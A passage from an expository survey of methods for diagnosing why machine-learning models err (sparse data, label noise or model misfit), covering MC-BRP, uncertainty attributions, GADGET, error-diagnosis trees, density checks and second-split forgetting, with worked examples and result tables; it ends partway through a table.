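Lucic and colleagues assume that large errors come from feature values that were uncommon in training. Their method, Monte Carlo Bounds for Reasonable Predictions (MC-BRP), looks for values that would have led to a smaller error. It counts an error as large if it exceeds the upper quartile of all errors by more than 1.5 times the distance between the quartiles. For each large error, it takes the five features that LIME ranks highest and follows four steps:

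1. It draws 10,000 new values for each feature from the normal range among cases with reasonable predictions.
2. It puts these values into the case and runs the model again.
3. It keeps the altered cases whose new prediction is close enough to the true outcome that the error is no longer large.
4. It reports the mean of each feature in the kept cases, plus or minus one standard deviation, as the reasonable range.

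The method also reports whether sales rise or fall with each feature. For one store, the result was:

| Feature | Value for this store | Range for a reasonable prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Contract hours | 9,628 | 4,140–6,565 |
| Advertising costs | 18,161 | 8,290–15,322 |
| Transactions | 97,332 | 51,219–75,600 |
| Headcount | 226 | 95–153 |
| Floor surface | 2,014 | 972–1,725 |

All five values are too high, which suggests that the model had too few examples of stores this large.

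To test their assumption, Lucic and colleagues applied the method to every case in the test data. All five values were outside the reasonable range for 48 per cent of the large errors, but also for 24 per cent of the other predictions. Only 4 per cent of predictions had large errors, so about 1 in 13 of the cases with all five values outside the range had a large error. In a study with 75 people, those who saw such tables agreed more often that they understood why the model makes large errors. The study did not test whether the suggested cause was correct.

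A wrong record can produce the same table as an unusual store. Suppose a store sells goods worth 2 million, the model correctly predicts 2 million, and a clerk enters 1 million. The method searches for feature values that would lower the prediction to 1 million. The resulting table will show too many staff and too much floor space, although the only fault is the clerk's typing error.

The opposite mistake is possible when only a combination of values is rare. If the training data contain many five-bedroom houses in the suburbs and many small flats in the centre, a five-bedroom flat in the centre has no unusual value in any column, even though the data may contain nothing like it.

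Attributing the uncertainty avoids the problem of the typing error because it does not use the case's recorded outcome. Watson and colleagues trained boosted decision trees on four datasets and then added a little random noise to one feature of the test data. The uncertainty attributions for that feature became large, some positive and some negative, even though its values rarely left the range seen in training.

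This approach depends on a model that becomes less certain where data are lacking. Sokol, Thies and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, point out that linear classifiers instead become more certain with distance from the boundary between the classes, even where there are no data. Attributions of a linear model's uncertainty could therefore make a rare value look like a reason for confidence.

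Another option is to train an ensemble and attribute the disagreement among its models to the input features. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026) uses the variance of each feature's attribution across the ensemble. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects* (2024) also uses the covariances, which attribute uncertainty to pairs of features. Leaving out the covariances can make models appear to disagree when their predictions are the same. Suppose one model attributes 30 of a price difference to area and 70 to location, and another attributes 70 to area and 30 to location. Each feature's attribution has a variance of 400, but both models predict the same price. The covariance is −400 and counts twice in the variance of the prediction, so it cancels the two features' variances.

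### Features that drive the scatter as a sign of noise

Watson and colleagues use two features, *x* and *z*, that each vary between 0 and 1, to illustrate how noise shows up in attributions. The outcome follows a normal distribution with mean *x* and standard deviation *z*. An attribution of the prediction gives all the credit to *x*, although *z* determines how far the outcomes scatter. An attribution of the entropy does give credit to *z*.

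They then tested the idea on simulated data with ten features, five of which affected only the mean of the outcome and five only its variance. One model predicted the outcome, and a second predicted the size of the first model's errors. With 2,000 training cases, each model's attributions for the five features irrelevant to its prediction clustered around zero. In a version with 5,000 cases, they deleted up to half of the feature values. With half deleted, the attributions still ranked the features that affected the variance above the others with an AUROC of 0.682, where random guessing would score 0.5.

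For images, the approach can produce plausible explanations that do poorly in tests. *Attribution of Predictive Uncertainties in Classification Models* (Perez, Skalski and colleagues, 2021) shows a photo from a dog-or-cat classification task in which a leash and a human hand contributed to the uncertainty. In the paper's quantitative tests, however, simple adaptations of LIME and of SHAP, a widely used method for estimating Shapley values, generally attributed uncertainty poorly. The paper's own method, which uses a generative model to keep the intermediate images realistic, did better.

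These attributions can also be misleading when a model is too simple, because its misfit can look like aleatoric uncertainty. Suppose the outcome is exactly *x*², with *x* spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best straight line is *x* − 1/6, and its squared error is about 0.028 at both ends but only 0.007 in the middle. If a second model were fitted to these squared errors, its attributions would assign the apparent noise to *x*, although the outcomes contain no noise. Watson and colleagues' simulation largely avoided this problem because their first model was flexible enough to fit the mean.

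Feature attributions can also miss label noise. If annotators flip one label in five at random throughout the dataset, no feature affects the noise, so none should receive credit for it. When a feature does affect the scatter, the attribution cannot show whether wrong records or an omitted variable caused it.

### Effects that change within a region as a sign of complexity

A partial dependence plot shows how a model's average prediction changes as one feature varies. The average can hide large differences between cases, so *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (2013) draws a separate curve for each case. If the curves have different shapes, the feature interacts with others, meaning its effect depends on their values.

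The next step is to find regions in which the curves agree. Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*, give the example of a model of bike rentals. The predicted effect of the hour of the day is different on working days and other days, so a single average curve represents neither well. Their method, GADGET, measures the variation among the curves for feature *j* in a region *A*:

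$$L_j(A,x_j)=\sum_{i\in A}\big(h_i(x_j)-\bar h_A(x_j)\big)^2$$

Here *hᵢ(xⱼ)* is the height of case *i*'s curve at feature value *xⱼ*, after shifting each curve to have a mean of zero, and *h̄_A(xⱼ)* is the average height in the region. GADGET adds up this variation over a grid of values and all the features of interest. It then tries every threshold on every candidate feature, chooses the split that leaves the least variation in the two parts, and repeats the process within each part.

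In one test, the outcome rose with *x₁* at a slope of 3 when *x₃* was positive, and fell at the same rate otherwise. Herbinger and colleagues trained a neural network on 500 cases. The average curve for *x₁* was nearly flat, as if the feature had no effect. A single split at *x₃* = −0.003 removed 98.6 per cent of the variation among the individual curves.

An earlier method, *REPID* (2022), makes such splits for one feature at a time. It was a response to methods that cluster curves by shape, which can mix different interactions in one cluster. *Effector* (2024), a software package, scores how much individual effects vary around each average curve and uses the scores to decide which features to split.

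Sparse data can look like a complex relationship in these plots. When Herbinger and colleagues made *x₁* and *x₃* strongly correlated, the training data no longer contained low values of one with high values of the other. The curves still extended into those combinations, where the network could only extrapolate. Accumulated local effects plots reduce the problem by changing the feature only slightly from its actual value in each case.

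Noise can also create interactions, because a flexible model may fit random patterns. Herbinger and colleagues therefore shuffle the outcomes among the cases, retrain the model and measure again how much its curves vary. After many repetitions, they keep only the features whose curves vary more in the original model than chance would explain.

A bigger problem is that the curves describe the model, which may have missed the complexity. A linear model fitted to the same 500 cases would give *x₁* a slope near zero in every case. Its curves would be parallel, so the region would look simple even though the relationship is too complex for the model. The neural network's curves varied strongly, yet it explained 94 per cent of the variation in new outcomes. Strong interactions show that a model has learned something complex, which may be one reason it is accurate. To diagnose a rigid model, an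 analyst can fit a more flexible one and check whether the features' effects in the flexible model change within the weak region.

### Attributions are least stable where the model is uncertain

Calculating Shapley values requires predictions for cases in which some features are unknown. The usual solution is to fill the gaps with values from other cases, which creates unrealistic combinations. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a dataset whose third feature is the product of the first two. Filling in the third feature from another case almost always breaks this relationship. The model has learned little about such inputs, but its predictions for them still affect the attribution.

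Using only realistic combinations creates a different problem, because a redundant column can change the ranking. In the earlier house-price example, area contributed 55 and location 45. If the table also lists the area in square feet, Kumar and colleagues' formulas give 25 to each area column and 50 to location. Location becomes the most important feature, although every prediction stays the same.

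Several recent experiments measured how stable attributions are in uncertain regions. Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition*, compared the SHAP attributions of each test case with those of very similar inputs, using ten tabular datasets and three ways of estimating aleatoric uncertainty. In 27 of the 30 combinations of dataset and estimation method, the attributions tended to change more where this uncertainty was higher. These positive correlations ranged from 0.05 to 0.68, so the tendency was often weak. With the 30 per cent of cases with the highest epistemic uncertainty removed, 29 of the 30 correlations were positive.

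Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne (2026), in *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, found a similar pattern for epistemic uncertainty. They grouped the test cases of three datasets by low, medium or high uncertainty, added slight noise to the inputs and compared the feature rankings before and after. The rankings were most stable in the low group, somewhat less stable in the medium group and much less stable in the high group.

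Mikriukov and colleagues also tested whether discarding the most uncertain half of the cases would leave mainly stable explanations. For datasets of rice and bean varieties, nearly all the remaining explanations were stable. For a dataset of wines with subjective quality ratings, only 73.5 per cent were, up from 64.8 per cent when they discarded a tenth of the cases. They suggest that noise in the ratings makes the epistemic uncertainty similar across the whole dataset, which leaves little basis for separating good explanations from bad ones.

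In another test, they replaced the features that SHAP ranked highest with typical values. The predictions changed much more in cases with low epistemic uncertainty, which suggests that the rankings were more accurate in those cases. Part of the difference may be because confident predictions start further from 50:50 and have more room to change on the scale used.

Sparse sampling and noisy outcomes tend to make attributions less reliable in the regions that need a diagnosis. An analyst can repeat the attributions with slightly altered inputs and retrained models, and disregard feature rankings that keep changing. Averaging over all cases in a region reduces random variation but does not remove errors that the cases share.

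Zhu and colleagues propose rejecting the attribution when epistemic uncertainty is high and reporting the lack of training data as the explanation. Their example is the most uncertain test case in a dataset of glass samples. SHAP ranked its barium content and refractive index highest, and a plot of these two features showed that the case was far from the training data. They present this as a reason to reject the attribution, but the attribution did identify two features on which the sample was unusual, and plotting the sample with the training data on those features revealed the likely cause.

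## The view that the surrounding data points show the cause

The plot of the glass sample is a simple case of another approach, which explains an error by looking at how far away the nearest training points are, what outcomes they have and how well the model predicts them. If sampling is sparse, the nearest points should be far away. If outcomes are noisy, close neighbours should have different outcomes. If the relationship is too complex for the model, close neighbours should mostly have similar outcomes, but the model should get many of them wrong.

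### Measuring how mixed the classes are

In 2002 Ho and Basu attributed the difficulty of a classification problem to ambiguous classes, sparse data and a complex boundary between the classes. Classes are ambiguous if no method can separate them with the recorded features. *How Complex is your classification problem?* (Lorena, Garcia and colleagues, 2018) surveys the measures developed from this work. These measures require only the training data.

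One of them, N1, uses a minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of lines that connects all the points. N1 is the share of points with a line to a point of another class. Suppose ten houses are evenly spaced by floor area, and their classes, from smallest house to largest, are AAAAABBBBB. The tree joins each house to the next, so only the fifth and sixth have a line to the other class, and N1 is 0.2. If the third house were B, N1 would rise to 0.5.

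That third label may be wrong, or houses in a narrow range of sizes may belong to class B. N1 is the same in both cases. Lorena and colleagues note that complex boundaries, overlapping classes and wrong labels all raise it. Collecting data on more houses in that range, or measuring the third house again, could show which explanation is right. N1 can also be high when a straight line separates the classes perfectly, if points on opposite sides of the line are closer to each other than to other points in their own class.

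The survey's measures of sparsity describe the whole dataset, so they can miss sparse sampling in one part of it. The simplest measure is the number of features divided by the number of points. For 10,000 houses with ten features, it is 0.001, which is reassuringly low even if only three of the houses are farmhouses.

*Geometrical Complexity of Classification Problems* compares groups of problems, including some with random labels, and finds that groups that overlap heavily on one measure may separate clearly when several measures are combined. It also suggests using the measures to characterise regions where no classifier does well.

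### A decision tree that chooses between two causes

Zhou, Blanchart and colleagues (2023), in *Why is the prediction wrong?*, combine such measures to diagnose individual errors. They study two-class problems and underfitted models, which are about as inaccurate on their training data as on new data. For each misclassified point, their method chooses between "weak model", which calls for a more flexible model, and "mixed classes", which calls for more informative features. It finds the nearest training points, equal in number to 5 per cent of the dataset, and computes:

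- the model's accuracy among these neighbours, and its confusion matrix, which counts the right and wrong predictions for each class;
- the model's confidence at the point and its average confidence among the neighbours, where confidence is |*p* − 0.5|/0.5 for a predicted probability *p*;
- the average distance to "allies", the neighbours with the same label as the point, and to "opponents", those with the other label.

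It also measures the share of opponents among the points linked to the misclassified point in a spanning tree. If the model is an ensemble of decision trees, another measure counts how often the point and its neighbours fall in the same leaf. A separate decision tree then turns all these numbers into a diagnosis.

Training this tree requires errors with known causes, so Zhou and colleagues made their own. They split a dataset in half, trained a strong model on each half and deleted the points that the other half's model got wrong. After two or three rounds, strong models classified about 99.9 per cent of the remaining points correctly. Any new errors on these points would then come from a change that the researchers made:

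- For "weak model", they trained a less flexible model on the cleaned data. On images of handwritten 3s and 8s, for example, they cut a neural network's hidden layer from 200 units to 10.
- For "mixed classes", they converted the features into principal components, which are uncorrelated combinations of the original features, and dropped those that carried the most variance. They then trained a strong model on what was left.

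The eight datasets ranged in size from 767 medical records to 32,833 songs. The other six covered digits, clothing, weather, staff records, drinking water and banknotes. Zhou and colleagues used boosted decision trees and neural networks on each. In the table, precision is the share of the tree's diagnoses of a given cause that are correct, and recall is the share of errors with that cause that the tree identifies.

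| How the tree was tested | Precision, weak model | Precision, mixed classes | Recall, weak model | Recall, mixed classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on four larger datasets, tested on the three smallest | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Trained on four random datasets, tested on the other four | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Trained on errors of one model type, tested on the other | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
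| Trained and tested on a random split of all errors | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.90 |

The tree therefore still works on unfamiliar datasets and models, though less well. It can also output "good prediction", with a precision between 0.94 and 0.98. This output adds little, because the method needs the point's true label to tell allies from opponents, and anyone with the label can see whether the prediction was right. The trees had between 153 and 188 leaves, too many for a person to take in, although they relied mostly on five or six measures.

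### Two misclassified houses

In an invented example of the diagnosis, a model predicts whether a house will sell within a month. The training data contain 400 houses, so the method looks at 20 neighbours. Houses A and B both sold within a month, but the model predicted that they would not.

| Among the 20 neighbours | House A | House B |
|---|---|---|
| Sold | 17 | 10 |
| Sold, but the model predicted no sale | 14 | 7 |
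| Accuracy of the model | 30% | 50% |
| Average confidence of the model | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Average distance to sold houses | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| Average distance to unsold houses | 1.60 | 1.15 |
| Distance ratio, true labels | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Distance ratio, predicted labels | 0.45 | 0.32 |

The distance ratio is apparently the distance to allies divided by the sum of the distances to allies and opponents. In the first test above, the main rule for "weak model" required a ratio of at most 0.435 and more than 17 per cent false negatives, which here are sold houses that the model predicted would not sell. House A meets both conditions. Most houses like it sold, especially the closest ones, so the features contain the information that the model did not capture.

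The main rule for "mixed classes" required more than 3 per cent false negatives, an average confidence above 0.097, a ratio above 0.501 with the true labels and a ratio of at most 0.381 with the predicted labels. House B meets all four conditions. The model separates House B's neighbours into two groups, but the true outcomes don't match these groups, and sold houses are no closer to House B than unsold ones.

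### What the tree cannot diagnose

Suppose a clerk records a sale for House C, which never sold. Of its 20 neighbours, 18 did not sell, and the model predicts all 20 correctly. There are no false negatives, so House C meets neither rule, and the diagnosis would come from some minor branch of the tree. A person with the same numbers might notice that the model is right about every neighbour and check House C's record.

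The tree probably saw few such cases in training, because the cleaning step deletes points that strong models get wrong. It removed at most about 1 per cent of the banknotes, but between 43 and 55 per cent of the songs, depending on the type of model. The deleted points are the naturally difficult ones, which an analyst would most want to understand. The reported precision and recall apply only to manufactured faults.

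"Mixed classes" also covers several causes that need different repairs. Omitted variables and widespread label noise both mix the classes. Zhou and colleagues define the category as an area where different training samples would give very different boundaries. This can also happen when the pattern is complex but free of noise, if there are too few points to trace it.

There is no diagnosis for sparse sampling, and the large neighbourhood tends to hide it. In a dataset of 10,000 houses, a neighbourhood of 5 per cent contains 500. If only three houses in the dataset are farmhouses, at least 497 of a new farmhouse's neighbours are something else, and the measures mostly describe suburban houses. Zhou and colleagues would like to include overfitted models, which fit their training data much better than new data, but warn that this may need finer diagnoses. Where classes overlap, a weak model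 underfits and a strong one overfits, and both do badly on new cases.

### Checking for sparse sampling

The simplest check for sparse sampling is the distance from a case to its nearest training points. Dividing by volume turns that distance into a density. *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (2026), which uses density to help find misclassified inputs, gives the formula

$$\hat f(x)=\frac{k}{n\,c_d\,r_k(x)^d}$$

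where *n* is the number of training points, *d* is the number of features, *r_k(x)* is the distance to the *k*-th nearest point and *c_d* is a constant that depends on *d*. With 1,000 houses and two features, a case whose fifth-nearest neighbour is 0.1 away has a density of 0.16. If that neighbour is 0.5 away, the density is 0.0064, or 25 times lower.

Another way to estimate density is to place a small bump on every training point and add up the bumps. Schultz, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models*, convert the result into a score between 0 and 1:

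$$\text{dissimilarity}(x)=1-\frac{\text{density at }x}{\text{highest density at any training point}}$$

Their bumps have a limited width, so a score of 1 means that no training point's bump reaches the case. They prefer density to plain distance because a case next to a single outlier can be as close to its nearest neighbour as a case surrounded by many training points.

A third check is whether the case lies inside the convex hull of the training data, the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains every point. According to *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020), a model probably interpolates between known points inside the hull and has to extrapolate outside it. But the hull can contain large empty areas. Schultz and colleagues give the example of training points on a circle, where the hull includes the empty middle. *Identification of High-Reliability Regions of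 Machine Learning Predictions Based on Materials Chemistry* (2023) draws the hull around accurately predicted materials only, so that it marks reliable regions, as the rules for the oxide models did.

### Why many features make these checks unreliable

With many features, nearly every new case is outside the hull. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) explains that volume concentrates near the boundary of a high-dimensional shape. If each feature runs from 0 to 1, the region within 0.05 of an edge makes up 19 per cent of the space with two features, 65 per cent with ten and more than 99.99 per cent with a hundred. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021) concludes that, above about 100 dimensions, a new point almost never falls inside the hull of any realistically sized dataset. Many models predict such points accurately, so a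 point's being outside the hull is not evidence that sparse sampling is a problem there.

Distances also become less informative as the number of features grows. For features that vary independently and evenly between 0 and 1, the squared distance between two random points has a standard deviation of 84 per cent of its mean with two features, but less than 4 per cent with 1,000, so most pairs of points are about equally far apart. Density estimates, however, exaggerate differences in distance, because they raise the distance to the power *d*, the number of features. With ten features, a neighbour five times further away divides the estimated density by almost 10 million, so small errors in the distance cause large errors in the density.

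Schultz and colleagues measured the effect on a dataset on how impurity atoms move in metals. They used the density score to separate reliable predictions from unreliable ones, and scored the separation with F1, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect result. F1 was about 0.09 higher with 25 or 50 features than with larger sets of up to 1,000. They recommend reducing the features to a modest number first.

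### Whether the error rises with distance

A model may still predict accurately for a case far from its training data, so we need to check whether errors grow as the data become sparser. Schultz and colleagues tested this on four materials datasets and one artificial dataset, with four types of model. They withheld whole clusters of data to obtain test cases unlike the training data, and counted a prediction as reliable if its error was smaller than the average error from always guessing the mean.

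Errors generally rose with the dissimilarity score. With the best threshold for each of the 20 combinations of dataset and model, F1 ranged from 0.65 to 0.95. These figures make the method look better than it is, because in seven combinations the best threshold accepted practically every case as reliable. The score did better at ranking groups of cases. When Schultz and colleagues divided the cases into ten groups by dissimilarity, a threshold perfectly separated the accurate groups from the inaccurate ones in 16 of the 20 combinations. This was an easier task, since they chose each threshold on the same ten groups.

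They also shuffled the outcomes of the artificial dataset so that no model could learn them. The error was then high at every level of dissimilarity, including where training data were plentiful. An analyst can therefore plot the error in a weak region against the distance to the training data. If the error is high even for cases with many close neighbours, sparse sampling is unlikely to be the main cause.

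A rising curve is weaker evidence, because rare cases may also be noisier or harder to predict. Marey, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Less is more*, dealt with this objection in a study of a neural network that turns coarse weather maps into detailed ones. They trained 24 versions on between one and eight months of data from the Montreal–Ottawa area and tested them on months left out of training. The typical temperature error, in kelvins, was

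$$\text{error}=0.83+2.95\,d$$

where *d* is the distance between the average temperature and humidity of the test month and those of the training data, measured in standard deviations of the training data. This distance explained 90 per cent of the variance in the error, while the number of training months explained 7 per cent. A model trained on one July had an error of 26.7 K in January, and adding a second July only reduced it to 26.6 K. Adding two Mays to the two Julys reduced it to 14.3 K.

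When Marey and colleagues filled in the detail by plain interpolation of the coarse map, which needs no training, the error for the most distant January was only 5.2 K. The network's errors were far larger, so they came from the lack of similar training data rather than from January being hard to predict. However, the study used only eight different months, and the formula was least reliable for Januaries far from the training data.

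A pilot with 45 combinations of model and month compared several definitions of distance by how well each predicted the errors for a month left out of the calculation. The distance beyond a simple box around the training data explained 93 per cent of the variance, the distance to the centre of the data 90 per cent and the distance to the nearest training point 89 per cent. The share of the test month's conditions that lay outside the training data explained only 66 per cent. That share ignores how far outside each condition lay, which evidently matters.

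In materials science, *Accelerated Discovery of Materials with Extreme Work Functions through Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Fidelity Screening* (2026) applied Schultz and colleagues' method to a model that predicts the energy needed to remove an electron from a surface. The method wrongly classed 0.64 per cent of all cases as covered by the training data. Only about 10 per cent of cases were outside the training data, so it missed roughly one in 16 of those. The search was for surfaces with extreme values, but the method flagged every surface with a value above 7 electronvolts.

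### Distance depends on the representation

Any measure of distance between data points depends on which features it includes and how it scales them. Marey and colleagues' distance in temperature and humidity explained at most 38 per cent of the variance in their network's wind errors. Adding a distance based on winds higher in the atmosphere raised the share of variance explained from 9 to 63 per cent for east–west wind errors in unseen months. Neither distance predicted the errors in humidity. An analyst who had tried only the first distance might have ruled out sparse sampling as a cause of the wind errors.

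For images, these checks usually compare embeddings rather than pixels. This doesn't rescue the hull: *Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models* (2021) reports that test images lie outside the training hull even in the features that trained models extract. Density is more useful there. Sun, van Breugel and colleagues (2022), in *What is Flagged in Uncertainty Quantification?*, use it to add the diagnosis that Zhou and colleagues' tree lacks. Their method sorts uncertain cases into three categories, of which the last two can overlap:

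- "Out of distribution" means that the density of training points around the case is lower than around any training point. The suggested repair is to collect labelled data there.
- "Boundary" means that the case resembles correctly classified validation cases of a class other than the predicted one. Fine-tuning the model may help.
- "In-distribution misclassification" means that the case resembles validation cases that the model wrongly put in the predicted class. If the case is not also near a boundary, it may need a different representation or different training data.

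They tested the method on a mixture of ordinary handwritten digits, artificial digits that resemble two numbers at once, and pictures of clothing, which were absent from training. Its F1 score was 1.00 for clothing, 0.96 for boundary cases and 0.92 for likely misclassifications. But sparse regions in practice are rarely as distinct as clothing is from digits. The threshold is also lenient, so a new farmhouse that closely resembles the three in the training data could count as well covered, even though three sales are too few to determine its price. The boundary category includes both inherently ambiguous cases and cases that a better-fitted model could separate, so it doesn't distinguish noise from complexity.

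## The view that the course of training shows the cause

An analyst can also track how a neural network's classification of each training point changes during training, which distances and neighbours don't show. The network goes through the data many times, and each pass is called an epoch. After every epoch, the analyst can check which points the network classifies in line with their recorded labels. Researchers say that the network has learned a point when its classification matches the label, and that it has forgotten the point if the two later stop matching.

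Supporters of this approach claim that points that are hard for different reasons behave differently during training. Mislabeled points, unusual cases and complicated patterns may all take many epochs to learn, but the network should forget them at different speeds when it is then trained on other data.

### Earlier measures of difficulty

Toneva and colleagues counted forgetting events, in which a network misclassifies a point that it classified correctly one epoch earlier. They found that many images had no forgetting events once the network had learned them, and that removing those images from the training data did not reduce accuracy (recounted in *Not All Forgetting Is Equal*, Daga and Ramu, 2026). The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) reports that networks tend to forget both atypical and mislabelled examples, so the images with forgetting events are harder to interpret.

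Dataset cartography, which Swayamdipta and colleagues introduced in 2020, uses the probability *pₜ* that the model gives to the recorded label after epoch *t*. Over *T* epochs, it calculates

$$\text{confidence}=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}p_t,\qquad \text{variability}=\sqrt{\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}(p_t-\text{confidence})^2}$$

Points with high confidence and low variability are "easy to learn", those with low confidence and low variability are "hard to learn", and those with high variability are "ambiguous". *Data filtering methods for training language models* (Shevchenko and Bruches, 2026) describes hard-to-learn points as the main candidates for label errors, because the model keeps predicting a different class. For example, probabilities of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 give a confidence of 0.12 and a variability of 0.04, so the label is suspect. Probabilities of 0.2, 0.7, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.5 give a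 confidence of 0.50 and a variability of 0.23, so the point is ambiguous.

A correctly labelled farmhouse in a dataset of suburban houses could have the same low, steady probabilities as a suburban house with a wrong label, so neither measure can distinguish the two cases.

### Training on one half of the data, then on the other

Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, tried to separate such cases with a second round of training:

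1. Divide the training data at random into equal halves, A and B.
2. Train a network on A until it classifies every point in A as recorded.
3. Continue training the same network on B alone until it fits B as well.
4. After every epoch of both rounds, record the network's prediction for each point in A.

Each point *i* in A, with recorded label *yᵢ*, then has a learning time and a forgetting time:

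$$\text{learning time}_i=\min\{t:\ \hat y_i^{\,s}=y_i\ \text{for all}\ s\ge t\}\quad\text{(training on A)}$$

$$\text{forgetting time}_i=\min\{t:\ \hat y_i^{\,s}\neq y_i\ \text{for all}\ s\ge t\}\quad\text{(training on B)}$$

Here *ŷᵢˢ* is the prediction after epoch *s*. Only lasting changes count, so a point that the network gets right at epoch 3, wrong at epoch 4 and right from epoch 5 onwards has a learning time of 5.

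Suppose the network predicts whether a house will sell within a month. If half A contains a suburban house labelled with the wrong outcome, half B contains hundreds of similar houses that contradict the label, so the network should soon forget the error. If A contains the only farmhouse, nothing in B contradicts its label, so the network should forget it slowly. Flats in the old town may follow a complex pattern, but B contains many more of them, so training on B reinforces that pattern.

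The method produced this ordering in simulated data with ten classes, where complex groups had a weaker signal and rare groups had only a few points. The network quickly forgot mislabelled points, slowly forgot rare ones and never forgot complex ones. Learning time could not separate rare points from complex ones.

Maini and colleagues then built a test for each type of difficulty from real images. For label errors, they changed 10 per cent of the labels in both halves of CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes. The network learned many of the mislabelled photos at the same time as correctly labelled ones. During training on B, it soon forgot the mislabelled photos but never forgot a large share of the correctly labelled ones.

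To study complexity, they combined CIFAR-10 photos with handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, which are much easier to classify. Four digits shared their labels with four classes of photo. For instance, a 0 and an aeroplane had the same label. They again mislabelled 10 per cent of the examples. Learning time separated only the photos from the digits, and forgetting time separated only the mislabelled photos from the correctly labelled ones.

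The experiment on rarity used CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes form 20 groups of five. The tree group, for example, contains maple, oak, palm, pine and willow. The network had to name only the group. Within each group, the five classes had 500, 250, 125, 64 and 32 images. Across 20 random versions of this dataset, the network learned the smaller classes later, but forgetting time hardly depended on class size.

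The CIFAR-100 result gives little support to the claim that networks forget rare points slowly. However, the paper defines a rare point as one with only a handful of similar points in the whole dataset, and even the smallest classes had about 16 images in each half, so the network kept learning them while training on B. Maini and colleagues also tested photos of people and buses with naturally rare viewpoints, such as a bus seen from behind. The frequency of a viewpoint did not correlate strongly with how fast the network learned it, perhaps because some rare views are easy. The evidence for the full ordering is therefore the simulation and a proof for linear models, while the image tests mainly show that mislabelled points differ from the rest.

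### How well forgetting time finds wrong labels

For CIFAR-10, Maini and colleagues summarise their result as an AUROC of 0.94 for forgetting time, against 0.58 to 0.90 for measures that use only the training on A. Their detailed results are less favourable. A measure equivalent to cartography's confidence, which also needs only one round of training, scored 0.947:

| Dataset | Number of forgetting events | Learning time | Confidence | Share of epochs correct | Forgetting time | Learning and forgetting time combined |
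|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette (photos) | 0.781 | 0.834 | 0.786 | 0.912 | 0.931 | 0.957 |
| CIFAR-10 (photos) | 0.580 | 0.740 | 0.947 | 0.900 | 0.938 | 0.958 |
| CIFAR-100 (photos) | 0.300 | 0.700 | 0.860 | 0.899 | 0.865 | 0.926 |
| MNIST (digits) | 0.377 | 0.973 | 0.965 | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.998 |
| EMNIST (handwritten characters) | 0.386 | 0.987 | 0.984 | 0.990 | 0.987 | 0.997 |

Combining learning and forgetting time gave the best score on every dataset, though it tied for best on MNIST. The number of forgetting events scored worst. Its scores below 0.5 mean that mislabelled points tended to have fewer such events than correctly labelled ones. Maini and colleagues suspect that the network learns mislabelled points so late that it has little time left to forget them.

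*D2ACE* (2026), a method for choosing which examples to train on next, assumes that predictions for noisy points flip often, while those for hard but correctly labelled points stay wrong for long periods. It therefore prioritises points with a high loss and few flips. Cartography would flag these points as possibly mislabelled, so the same training history can lead one method to discard a point and another to train on it more.

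Forgetting time has a clearer advantage over learning time when an analyst deletes suspicious points. When some labels were wrong, accuracy on new photos improved if the points the network forgot first were deleted, but deleting the points it learned last did little better than deleting at random. Without added label errors, deleting the points it learned last did more harm than deleting at random, probably because they include rare but informative cases.

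The method also works on text. Maini and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They list ten sentences that it had forgotten by the third epoch on B, and all ten are mislabelled. For example, "Lacks depth" is labelled positive. But correctly labelled points can also be among the first forgotten. A network that distinguished horses from aeroplanes soon forgot horses against the sky and aeroplanes on green backgrounds, apparently because it relied on the background.

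### Why a linear model forgets wrong labels first

The proof uses a linear model with two classes, +1 and −1. Each point equals the mean of its group plus random noise, and the means of different groups are at right angles to each other. Half A contains one mislabelled point and one rare point, and half B contains neither kind. Training on B adds a weighted sum of B's points to the model's weights:

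$$\mathbf w_{\text{after}}=\mathbf w_{\text{before}}+\sum_{j\in B}\beta_j\,y_j\,\mathbf x_j,\qquad \beta_j\ge 0$$

The model classifies point *i* as recorded if the score *yᵢ* **w**·**x***ᵢ* is positive. Training on B changes this score by

$$\sum_{j\in B}\beta_j\,(y_i y_j)\,(\mathbf x_i\cdot\mathbf x_j)$$

The mislabelled point has the opposite label to the members of its own group in B, so *yᵢyⱼ* is −1 for each of them. Since **x***ᵢ*·**x***ⱼ* is typically large and positive for these members, they push its score down. For the rare point, **x***ᵢ*·**x***ⱼ* averages about zero, so its score drifts at random. If both points start with a score of 3 and the mislabelled point loses 1 per epoch, its score reaches zero after three epochs, while the rare point's is probably still near 3.

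After unlimited training on B, what the model learned from A no longer affects its predictions. The model does not predict the wrong label, and it has about a 50 per cent chance of classifying the rare point correctly. It still classifies complex points correctly, because B contains many others from the same group. The proof requires far more features than training points, which is plausible for some images and texts but not for a table of 10,000 houses with ten features.

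### Reading a region by the mix of its training points

An analyst can apply these measures to a weak region by comparing its training points with the rest of the data. In this invented example, half A contains 5,000 houses:

| Training points in half A | Number | Learned late | Forgotten fast | Forgotten slowly | Never forgotten | Likely cause of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All houses | 5,000 | 20% | 4% | 3% | 93% | – |
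| A district with careless records | 200 | 35% | 28% | 2% | 70% | Label noise |
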